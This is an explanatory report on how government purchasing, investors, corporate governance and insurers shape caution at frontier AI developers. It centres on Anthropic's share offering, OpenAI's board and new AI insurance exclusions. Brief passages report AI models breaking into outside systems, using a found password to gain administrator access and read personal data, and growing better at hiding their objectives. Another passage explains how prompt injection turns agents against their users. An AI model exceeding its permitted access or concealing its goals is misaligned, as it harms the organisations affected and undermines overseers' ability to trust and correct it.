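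These precautions protect more people outside the organization than a private company's checks do, because a public agency has duties to people who never chose its software. A benefits office, for example, has to consider what happens when a model wrongly rejects a claim. But the rules in M-25-21 depend on how an agency plans to use a model, so an agency that wants help drafting letters has no reason under them to ask whether the same model could help someone make a virus.

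A second memorandum, M-26-04, from December 2025, could give agencies evidence about catastrophic risk, although that isn't its purpose. It carries out Trump's order against "woke AI" and requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. To check this, agencies must ask developers for documents that include an acceptable use policy and a model card or something similar. A model card describes how a developer built and tested a model, and the cards for frontier models often report tests for dangerous abilities. However, nothing requires an agency to reject a model because of the results.

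Public buyers elsewhere have focused on similar harms. The European Union offers public bodies model contract clauses that they can use to require risk management, documentation and human oversight from AI suppliers. In March 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state officials to develop certifications in which AI suppliers would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. He also told officials to make their own judgement when the federal government labels a company a supply-chain risk, so a developer that loses federal work over its safeguards could still sell to the government of the most populous state.

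Federal purchasing could also weaken safeguards outside the military. In the same month, the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for civilian agencies, proposed a clause that would require AI suppliers to allow "any lawful" government use. If the clause were adopted, a developer that kept stricter limits would lose civilian sales as well as military ones.

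## Do investors and boards reward caution?

When a developer keeps a safeguard that drives customers away, its owners lose money. They may accept the loss if they think the safeguard prevents a bigger one, or they may press the company to drop it. Directors matter too, because they appoint the chief executive and can stop a release that worries them.

### How investors can influence a developer

Investors have the most power over a company when it still needs their money. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it had raised $65 billion from private investors, and a large investor in that round could have asked for outside evaluation or better security in return. But a threat not to invest works only if other investors would refuse too. Few large investors, if any, have publicly turned down a frontier developer over its safety practices.

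Developers have also relaxed their own standards to raise money. In a memo to staff that *WIRED* obtained in July 2025, Amodei said Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states. He disliked the idea of enriching dictators, but thought it would be hard to stay at the frontier without Gulf capital. Even very profitable companies may now want outside money. Around the time KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* appeared, Meta was reportedly considering a record $95 billion share sale to pay for AI.

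A large investor in a private company can often negotiate a board seat, which lets it see test results and plans that outsiders don't. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, holders of Anthropic's voting preferred shares elected one of its seven directors before the company's listing. One director can ask awkward questions but can't delay a model alone.

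Shareholders in a listed company can vote on directors and shareholder proposals, and they can sell their shares. A falling share price makes the founders poorer and makes it harder to recruit researchers, who take much of their pay in shares.

Finally, under American securities law, shareholders can sue for their losses if a company misled them. If a developer says its models are safe from theft when its own staff have found that they aren't, and its shares fall after a theft, shareholders could recover some of what they lost. This gives the developer a reason to describe its security accurately, but not necessarily to improve it. Fear of lawsuits can also make a company less candid. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

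Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how its directors strike that balance if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. But judges defer to directors who made an informed decision and had no personal conflict of interest. People the company harms can't bring such a suit unless they own enough shares. Anthropic concedes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this legal form does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders".

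### Why a diversified shareholder might want more caution

A pension fund that owns a small piece of thousands of companies has more reason to care about externalities than a founder with nearly all their wealth in one developer. If the fund owned shares in both Anthropic and the airline that the ShinyHunters hackers used Claude to break into, it would bear part of the airline's loss. The legal scholar Madison Condon made this argument about climate change in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), where she argued that a fund that owns the whole market has a financial reason to want its oil companies to pollute less.

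Imagine a developer worth $1.75 trillion, which was Anthropic's value after its first day of trading. A new safeguard would slow its growth and reduce its value by 2%, or $35 billion. The safeguard would also remove a 0.5% chance of a disaster that would bankrupt the developer and destroy $8 trillion of value at other listed companies. (Apart from the company's value, the figures are invented.)

Someone who owns shares only in the developer should oppose the safeguard, because it costs $35 billion and saves the company an expected $8.75 billion. The $8 trillion doesn't matter to this person, even if a court orders the developer to pay it, because shareholders can't lose more than they invested. A fund that owns 1% of every listed company should support the safeguard, because it loses $350 million from the developer's slower growth but avoids about $488 million in expected losses across all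 its holdings.

Such a fund also has little reason to care which developer wins the race. It should therefore favor a slowdown that applies to all developers, as would an insurer that covered several of them.

But rapid growth can easily reverse the result. If the safeguard cost the developer 4% of its value instead of 2%, the fund would lose $700 million and oppose it. A young AI company could plausibly lose 4% of its value from a delay. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier. The fund also owns chip makers and businesses that hope to save money with AI, so a delay would cost it money on those holdings too.

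Fund managers have their own reasons to favour growth. Their clients compare them with other managers every year, and a manager who avoids AI shares while they are rising may lose those clients long before any disaster.

Many of the harms AI causes never affect investors' portfolios. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's prospectus describes harms as costs to Anthropic and leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else. He thinks some of that harm may eventually hurt shareholders too. But one of his examples of harm AI has already done is a Kenyan worker whose job labelling toxic content was traumatic, and that worker's suffering probably won't lower any share price.

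### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, on 26 October 2026. It sets out five classes of shares, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Main holders | Right to profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| F | A company owned by seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
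| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes most directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |

The trust chooses four of the seven directors. Its trustees are not supposed to have a financial interest in Anthropic. They are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. The fifth trustee seat was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

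The trust can't simply order Anthropic to stop training a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives trustees no authority over strategy or daily management, so they influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. It is unclear when the directors would have to approve a release. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the law scholar Kevin Frazier, who had not seen any explicit requirement for managers to leave such a decision to the board.

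The founders' single Class F share decides who fills the other three seats and nearly everything else that shareholders vote on. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can control it. If a majority of them can't agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares, so a serious split among the founders could let outside investors decide a vote. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days.

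Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, although employees can't use their Class E shares to vote on whether to release a model. OpenAI's staff helped bring Altman back in 2023, so it is easy to imagine the founders and employees, who both own a great many shares, voting against the trust if its directors tried to stop a profitable model.

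### A shield against both kinds of investor

Suppose a hedge fund buys 10% of Anthropic's Class A shares and demands an end to safety delays. At most listed companies it could try to persuade other shareholders to replace the directors, but at Anthropic it would lose the vote even if every public shareholder agreed with it. A church pension fund that wanted longer delays would also lose. Anthropic tells Class A holders in its prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote.

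The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the founders' extra votes were meant to help insulate Anthropic's leaders from outside shareholders. Some of this protection should last after the founders leave, because the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. A hostile investor would need at least two elections to replace most of the directors.

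Protection from shareholders probably favours caution for now, since more shareholders are likely to ask for faster growth than for slower growth. But that depends on the founders and trustees wanting caution themselves. The forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* argues that Anthropic's board and trust are weak, and that fundraising and competition influence the company's decisions more than its formal safeguards do.

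Founders with voting control can still lose money when the share price falls. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. A $10 fall in the share price would cost each of them about $2.4 billion on paper, although they have pledged to give away 80% of their shares.

Anthropic's supplier contracts create another pressure that no share structure can block. By November the company had committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing power and infrastructure. KSL's *Anthropic surges after biggest IPO on record* puts the payments due within twelve months at $70 billion. That is about a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, adds that Anthropic must make some payments whether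 or not customers want the computing power, and that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere.

Anthropic has plenty of cash, so these contracts don't prevent it from delaying a model for a few weeks. Mowshowitz says it had $131 billion on hand even before the offering. A pause of several years would be much harder to afford.

### What Anthropic told investors about the danger

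Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages of its prospectus to risks. SpaceX, which went public in June, had a 38-page risk section, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

The warnings are highly unusual for a prospectus. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might advance faster than it could develop safety measures for them. It disclosed that four of its models had got into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

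The company also warned that its models were getting better at hiding their objectives, which could make their alignment harder to measure. On 2 November it added that it might "imminently" reach the point, described in its safety policy, at which AI dramatically accelerates progress.

Mowshowitz nevertheless thought Anthropic had played down the danger. Both reactions make sense, because the statements are alarming for a company selling shares but mild for one whose chief executive, Nolan reports, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%.

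Investors have no good way to use an estimate like that. If a buyer accepted the lower figure and assumed the shares would otherwise do well, a 10% chance of losing everything would reduce their value by 10%. The shares gained more than that on their first day of trading. Shareholders would lose no more money from human extinction than from bankruptcy, because a share price can't fall below zero.

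Anthropic also warned that a serious incident at any developer could hurt Anthropic's business. Its shareholders therefore have some reason to want rivals to be careful, and to support laws that require them to be.

Mowshowitz read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow its development only if the rest of the industry did too. He also thought the company understated how much it would sacrifice for safety. If so, it may have expected investors to dislike such sacrifices. The risk section gave investors another reason to worry about caution, because it described the political backlash to Anthropic's safety positions. The prospectus as a whole presented both carelessness and caution as financial risks.

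Amodei was firmer once the shares were on sale. At the opening bell on 19 November, he promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe and under human control. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he also told CNBC the company could drive at 200 miles an hour but might choose 90. Eleven days later he announced the delay in training the next model. Anthropic had not made this delay conditional on its rivals doing the same.

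### How investors received the offering

Investors were not put off, and Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had suggested. The public offering raised the most in history, about $93.5 billion including extra shares for the banks that ran the sale. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares. These companies have their own interest in Anthropic's growth, since several sell chips or computing power to AI developers.

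Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading 17% above the offer price, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

Investors paid more than Anthropic had first asked, although some analysts had expected its structure to put buyers off. In June, Axios suggested that some investors might pay less for a public benefit corporation. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 but said the prospectus could lower the score to 5.5, depending partly on whether the founders kept control, which they did. The price could have been higher with a conventional structure, but any discount was small enough for Anthropic to break the record.

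Investors often accept weak voting rights in companies they badly want to own. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in America in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with this structure have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years.

KSL quotes Amodei as saying that if Anthropic could show it was possible to make the right choices on safety and still succeed, others would be inspired to do the same. The offering supports the first part, because a company with a strong safety reputation raised a record sum. It does little to support the second, because investors also funded SpaceX, which set the previous record in June by raising $75 billion despite xAI's much weaker safety reputation.

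### Who could stop a release at other developers

OpenAI has a more explicit check on releases than Anthropic does. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which owns only 26% of the company but appoints and removes all its directors. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

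The people who hold this power may hesitate to use it. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to keep some directors more independent of the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

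Normally, an internal group assesses each model and Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision, which stands unless the committee overrules it. OpenAI's 2023 board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but that power was not enough to make his dismissal last.

| Developer | Who decides board elections | Separate body that could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust for four seats, the founders for three | The trust, but only through the directors it chooses |
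| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The foundation's safety committee |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | None |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | None |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | None |

Founders whose shares carry extra votes control the other three companies. Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta, and Page and Brin together have slightly more than half at Alphabet. Before SpaceX went public, Musk held about 42% of its equity and 79% of its votes, according to filings with American communications regulators. These founders could insist on a long safety delay without other shareholders being able to stop them, but nobody else could impose one against their wishes. xAI started as a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, as CNBC later reported.

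### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders who want more caution can put a proposal to a vote at a company's annual meeting. Most of these proposals only advise the board, but directors who ignore a popular one risk losing support when they next stand for election.

Shareholder proposals on AI have done fairly well at companies that no founder controls. In 2024, a request for Apple to report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines won 37.5% of the vote, and a similar one at Netflix won 43.3%. Both came from the AFL-CIO, an American trade union federation that was largely worried about workers. The shareholders who supported them were asking for information, which costs a company far less than delaying a model. The votes came before the incidents of 2026, so investors may be more concerned now.

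Founder control makes the same level of support look much weaker. If 43.3% of Meta's other shareholders voted for a proposal and Zuckerberg voted against it, the official result would be about 17%. Even if all of them voted for it, it would fail with 39%. At Anthropic, a proposal that every public shareholder supported would lose by 50.1% to 49.9% if the founders opposed it.

A founder can ignore such a result without risking the board's jobs, so shareholders who want to influence one of these companies have to rely on embarrassing it. They may also find it harder to get a proposal put to a vote. In November 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share markets, said it would stop reviewing most companies' reasons for leaving proposals off the ballot during the coming season of annual meetings. Companies could then exclude a proposal with less fear that the regulator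 would object.

### Do investments fall after a safety failure?

Armour, Mayer and Polo could measure how investors reacted to financial misconduct because they had dozens of cases, each with a clear announcement date. Nobody has a comparable set of AI safety failures. OpenAI is private and has postponed its public offering until 2027, so it has no daily share price. Google and Meta are publicly traded, but AI models are only part of what they sell. If a failure cost a $4 trillion company $20 billion, its shares would fall by 0.5%, and they often move more than that on a day with no news.

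The best-known share price falls followed product faults. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost nearly 8% of its value in a day in February 2023, after an advertisement for its Bard chatbot contained a factual mistake. A year later its shares fell by more than 4% after Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of people. Investors may have been punishing carelessness, but the mistakes also suggested that Google was falling behind. Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before the first fall. If investors mainly feared that Google was losing to competitors, their reaction gave it a reason to move faster.

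News that a model is dangerous is especially hard to interpret because it is often also evidence that the model is capable. A model that breaks into another company's systems without being asked has a serious safety problem, but it has also shown that it can do difficult work. An investor could reasonably expect its developer to face more lawsuits but also to sell more.

Private funding has continued through some serious failures. xAI announced a $20 billion round in January 2026 while people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. Anthropic's valuation rose from $965 billion in May to about $1.5 trillion at the offer price in November. In between, the government forced it to withdraw its two best models for several weeks, and Coxon accused it of gambling with people's lives. Some of the increase was money from new investors, and a rise of nearly half in quarterly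 revenue could explain most of the rest. The valuation might have risen further without these problems, but they didn't outweigh the growth.

Anthropic's delay of its next model was an early test of how the stock market treats a frontier developer that slows down for safety. *Fortune* reported in December that the shares had dropped below $83 within a week of the listing, but were about 45% above that price by 4 December, four days after Amodei announced the delay. Investors evidently didn't panic, but a newly listed share can swing this much for many reasons, and a six-week delay is small for a company whose revenue had grown twelvefold in a year.

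## What insurers cover, exclude and require

Shareholders profit when a developer grows quickly, but its insurers earn only a premium, so insurers have more reason to want caution. They can require it through underwriting, the process of deciding whom to cover and on what terms. An insurer can also add an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy. This protects the insurer, but the client can keep the rest of its cover without changing anything.

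### Policies that predate AI

Most businesses that use AI still rely on insurance designed for older risks. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a guide for policyholders by the law firm Fenwick, discusses several ordinary policies that might pay for AI losses.

| Policy | What it usually pays for | An AI loss it might cover |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injuries, damaged property, and some claims such as libel | A chatbot's advice leads a customer to hurt themselves |
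| Technology errors and omissions | Clients' losses from faulty technology or services | An AI agent deletes a client's records |
| Cyber | Break-ins and stolen data | A hacker tricks an AI assistant into revealing customers' details |
| Directors' and officers' liability | Claims against a company's leaders | Shareholders allege that executives misled them about AI |

The type of complaint mostly determines which policy pays. Suppose a payroll company's AI agent emails the bank details of a client's employees to a stranger and then fails to pay those employees. If the employees sue over the leak, the payroll company's cyber policy may cover the claim. If the client sues over the missed payments, the company's errors and omissions policy may cover it. If the share price falls, shareholders may sue the directors for overstating how reliable the agent was, which may trigger the company's directors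 and officers policy.

Many of these policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers call this silent cover, and whether the insurer pays can depend on a dispute over wording that nobody wrote with AI in mind. Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. After the 2017 NotPetya attack led to claims under policies that did not mention cyberattacks, the insurance market Lloyd's of London pushed its insurers to state explicitly whether they covered such attacks (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, 2026).

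Silent cover gives an insurer little influence over how its clients use AI, because the insurer has usually not asked about it. CSIS cites a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market, which found that insurers collected little information about AI when they assessed clients. Two law firms that use AI to draft contracts may well pay the same premium even if only one has a lawyer check every draft.

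In a July 2026 report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from "silent" cover, meaning policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI, and that nobody had priced this risk. AIUC helps sell explicit AI cover, so it gains if the estimate alarms insurers.

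AI agents make it especially uncertain what the old wording covers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, security chiefs were advised to check how their cyber and technology policies defined a "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy might not cover an agent that acts on its own. Hugging Face also had no contract with OpenAI to rely on. According to CSIS, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million of computing power for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed.

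### The standard exclusions

Many American insurers build their policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes three optional AI exclusions that the office released for use from January 2026.

| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes |
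|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only "personal and advertising injury" |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and finished work | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" is a standard insurance category that includes libel and some copyright claims over advertisements. With CG 40 48, an insurer could refuse to pay when a chatbot's output libels someone but could still have to pay when the chatbot's advice leads to an injury. With CG 40 47, the insurer could refuse to pay in both cases.

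All three forms apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, meaning a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. That definition includes chatbots and image generators but probably leaves out some older kinds of AI, such as a program that only flags suspicious card payments.

The insurer W. R. Berkley has written what it calls an absolute exclusion for AI in its directors' liability, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies (fiduciary policies cover people who manage benefits such as staff pensions). Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* quotes the exclusion as applying to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. It also excludes claims over a company's statements about AI, and its definition of AI is broad enough to include software that companies used long before ChatGPT. An AI developer would have little use for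 a policy with this clause, since nearly everything it does involves AI. Hamilton, another insurer, has used a narrower exclusion for claims "in any way involving" generative AI.

Regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for AI exclusions, most often in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The applicants included Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and describes the industry as "regulating by withdrawal".

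An insurer might not use an exclusion it has permission to use. AIG obtained permission but said it had no current plans to use it. A Verisk executive who helped write the standard forms said in July that he did not know how many insurers had adopted them (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). *What construction companies should know*, from the broker Gallagher, reports that CG 40 47, one of these forms, is beginning to appear on policies. A co-founder of Testudo had predicted that 95% of insurers would use the new exclusions immediately, but Testudo sells AI insurance and could gain customers among the companies that lost cover.

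Companies can often negotiate AI exclusions out of their policies at renewal, according to Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (2026), advice from a law firm that represents policyholders. An insurer that insists on a broad exclusion may also lose business to one that doesn't. Courts usually read exclusions narrowly, and an insurer must generally defend a whole lawsuit if the policy might cover any part of it. By July, no leading case had settled how courts would read AI exclusions.

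Verisk confirmed on 10 July that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents. Eleven days later, OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

None of the standard exclusions depends on how carefully a developer tested its model, so a hospital loses the same cover whether it uses a model from a careful developer or a less careful one. The hospital would then have to pay more of the compensation for patients harmed by the model, giving it a stronger reason to choose an accurate one. But it would not normally have to pay if a terrorist used the same model to make a weapon, so losing cover gives it no new reason to care about safeguards against that.

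### Insurance that names AI

A smaller group of insurers sells affirmative cover, meaning policies that explicitly insure against AI losses. Some are for companies that build AI systems and others for businesses that use them.

| Seller | Main buyers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Companies with AI agents, such as the voice AI company ElevenLabs | Agents' false answers, data leaks and copyright infringement, up to $50 million |
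| Armilla | Businesses that rely on AI systems, and some suppliers | Poor performance, false answers and breaches of regulations, up to $25 million |
| Munich Re | Suppliers that guarantee an AI system's performance | Failure to meet an agreed accuracy or error rate |
| Testudo | Businesses that use another company's generative AI | Harm to others from the AI's output, including injuries and libel |
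| AXA XL | Companies that develop or run their own generative AI models | Corrupted training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act |

The coverage limits are low compared with what a frontier developer could owe. They better suit the businesses that use its models, which bear much of the risk because developers' contracts restrict what customers can recover.

AIUC comes closest to making safety a condition of insurance. It ties its cover to an audit against AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents. The standard deals with privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society, so it goes beyond protecting the buyer. But a company that builds an agent on someone else's model has limited control over the model itself. It can add filters, restrict what the agent can do, or switch to another developer.

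Munich Re has used a narrower approach since 2018. It agrees a performance target with the supplier and pays if the system misses it. CSIS describes one case in which Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages before insuring its performance. This kind of insurance gives the supplier a reason to make the tool accurate, but the tool could still run on a model that helps hackers.

Other insurers ask for less. Clients must answer structured questions about AI governance from Beazley's underwriters to get cover, although cyber insurers' experience suggests that good answers to questionnaires don't always mean good practice. Testudo promised customers it would not carry out intrusive audits. Its chief executive told Ross (2026) that it can quote a price within an hour, using high-level facts about the customer's business, the customer's use of AI and which developer supplies the underlying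 model.

If insurers charged less when a business used a safer developer's model, even customers with no interest in AI safety would have a reason to prefer that developer. But the discount would have to be large to make them switch. If a company spends $1 million a year on a less safe developer's model and $40,000 on AI insurance, a 20% discount for switching would save it $8,000 a year, which is unlikely to cover the cost of rebuilding its software.

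Testudo studies American lawsuits to see where claims come from. A developer with poor safeguards against biological weapons could therefore look safer than one whose models often produce libel, because nobody has yet sued over such safeguards.

### What the new policies leave out

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions in May 2026. For each of the 1,430 pairs, three people independently judged from public material whether the insurer claimed to cover the threat, excluded it, left its coverage unclear or took no position.

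Insurers had taken a position in 461 combinations. They claimed to cover the threat in 53% of these, were unclear in 27% and excluded it in 20%. Leung and colleagues treat the 53% as an upper limit because they counted a threat as covered if an insurer's advertising named it. The insurer might still refuse a claim under the policy itself, and no detailed loss figures had been published for any of the new AI products.

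CSIS reproduces a much bleaker table from the Geneva Association, an insurers' think tank. The table checks 14 kinds of AI risk against eight main types of corporate insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. The two results contradict each other less than they seem to, because Leung and colleagues included many specialist AI products, while the Geneva Association looked at ordinary policies, most of which were never meant to cover every kind of loss in the table.

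Insurers also seem to cover some threats because they are easy to insure rather than because they are common. In a companion paper, Leung and colleagues matched the threats they studied to 3,054 publicly documented incidents. Seven products claimed to cover model drift, in which a system becomes less accurate as the world changes, but the researchers found no incidents of it. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, but only three products claimed to cover it.

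Insurers might usefully require companies to limit what their AI agents can do. An agent that reads emails or web pages can mistake instructions hidden in them for instructions from its user. If it can also read private files and send messages, an attacker can use it to steal data. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". A company can prevent this kind of theft by removing any one of the three abilities, for example by stopping the agent from sending anything outside the company.

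An insurer could require this or charge more for agents with all three abilities. Leung and colleagues recommend that underwriters consider it before accepting a client, but they found no product that appeared to price it. Such a rule would protect both the company and outsiders whose data it holds.

The worst dangers from frontier models are mostly missing from this market. The 55 threats include someone tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, but not a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Most buyers of this insurance worry about security problems in business software, and the list comes mainly from catalogues of those problems. No product in the study covers the combined losses if one widely used model fails at many companies at once.

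### How OpenAI and Anthropic insure themselves

In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, though a second source said the real figure was much lower (cited in Insurance Journal, 2025). Everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover was far too small for the multibillion-dollar copyright lawsuits OpenAI faced. Aon's Kevin Kalinich said that insurers did not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide AI models.

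Malik's *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan To Use Investor Funds To Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits* reports that both companies had ordinary business insurance but were considering using investors' money for future settlements. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* describes OpenAI's idea as a form of self-insurance that would draw on the roughly $60 billion it had raised. Both companies reportedly looked at setting up captive insurers.

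A developer that self-insures has more reason to avoid mistakes, because it pays for them itself. However, with no outside insurer's money at stake, nobody outside the company needs to inspect its safety practices before coverage begins.

Anthropic's copyright settlement shows how little insurers may contribute to a very large claim. Authors sued the company over pirated copies of about half a million books that it obtained to train Claude. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book. The Decoder reports that Anthropic was using internal resources to help fund the settlement, and CSIS describes the money as coming from the company's balance sheet. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus later disclosed that insurance had not paid the full amount. It is unclear how much insurers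 paid, if anything.

The settlement gave Anthropic a strong reason to get its training data legally. The authors were third parties, so Anthropic had to pay for harm to outsiders, but the pressure came from copyright law. That pressure would have been weaker if an insurer had paid the whole $1.5 billion.

Anthropic now has much more money, and the settlement would amount to about 1% of the cash it held even before its stock market listing. Anthropic still presents insurance as a problem in its prospectus. Sellers reports that the company discloses uncapped promises to compensate others, and that directors' and officers' insurance has become more expensive. The higher price is weak evidence about safety, because companies usually pay more for this insurance when they list their shares and more people can sue them.

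### Whether insurers have changed a frontier developer

There is no well-known case of an insurer getting a frontier developer to test a model more thoroughly, delay its release or improve its safeguards. Private contracts could contain such conditions without outsiders knowing. But a developer that had agreed to a demanding condition would have a reason to tell customers and officials, and no leading developer has drawn much attention to one.

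An insurer's threat to raise premiums may not change a developer's behaviour if complying would cost more than the cover is worth. Suppose OpenAI pays $15 million a year for $300 million of AI cover (the premium is invented), and its insurer threatens to double the price unless OpenAI accepts an evaluation that would cost it $1 billion in delayed sales. OpenAI would do better to pay the extra $15 million. Even losing the policy in a year when it would have claimed the full $300 million would cost it less than the evaluation.

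Ordinary general liability and cyber policies may give insurers more power over AI developers, because a developer that couldn't buy them could lose business customers worth far more than the cover. So far, though, insurers have rewritten these policies mainly to exclude AI losses. An insurer that demanded better safety practices could also lose the client to a competitor that excluded AI losses instead.

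Insurers also know less about frontier models than they need to. A June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which CSIS cites, concluded that restricted releases and outdated public tests had left insurers unable to evaluate the most advanced models. Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model for safety because it was so good at finding software flaws, but this made the model harder for insurers to assess. An insurer that can't tell how dangerous a model is may charge a careful developer extra or refuse to cover it.

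If developers let insurers see the findings of embedded evaluators, an insurer could charge less to a developer with good results, or refuse to renew a policy until the developer fixed a serious problem. Anthropic has a reason to welcome such a discount, since its prospectus warns that extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A laggard that refused to admit evaluators might have to pay more, but it could insure itself instead.

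## Can reputation or insurance put a price on catastrophe?

Insurers would struggle to price the worst AI disasters even if they could read every evaluator's report. These are tail risks, meaning small chances of very large losses. Premiums and reputation work best when accidents happen fairly often and somebody can pay for the damage, but an AI catastrophe may meet neither condition.

### Why tail risk is hard to price

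Insurers usually set premiums by studying past claims, and there has never been an AI catastrophe to study. Trout considers this a trivial objection to insuring against one, because every new risk starts without a history and insurers have priced some of them well. A 1981 study calculated from the premiums for American nuclear plants that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in every 400 years of operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. Later accident data showed that the insurers' estimate was closer.

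Insurers have done much worse with dangers they hadn't thought about. Before 11 September 2001, American insurers typically covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost the industry $32.5 billion. Trout finds the same pattern in the COVID-19 pandemic. Life insurers, which had models of epidemics, coped fairly well. Cyber insurers hadn't expected a pandemic to affect them, but claims rose sharply as criminals exploited anxious people working from home. An insurer might therefore price the risk of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid reasonably and still miss a disaster that nobody has described.

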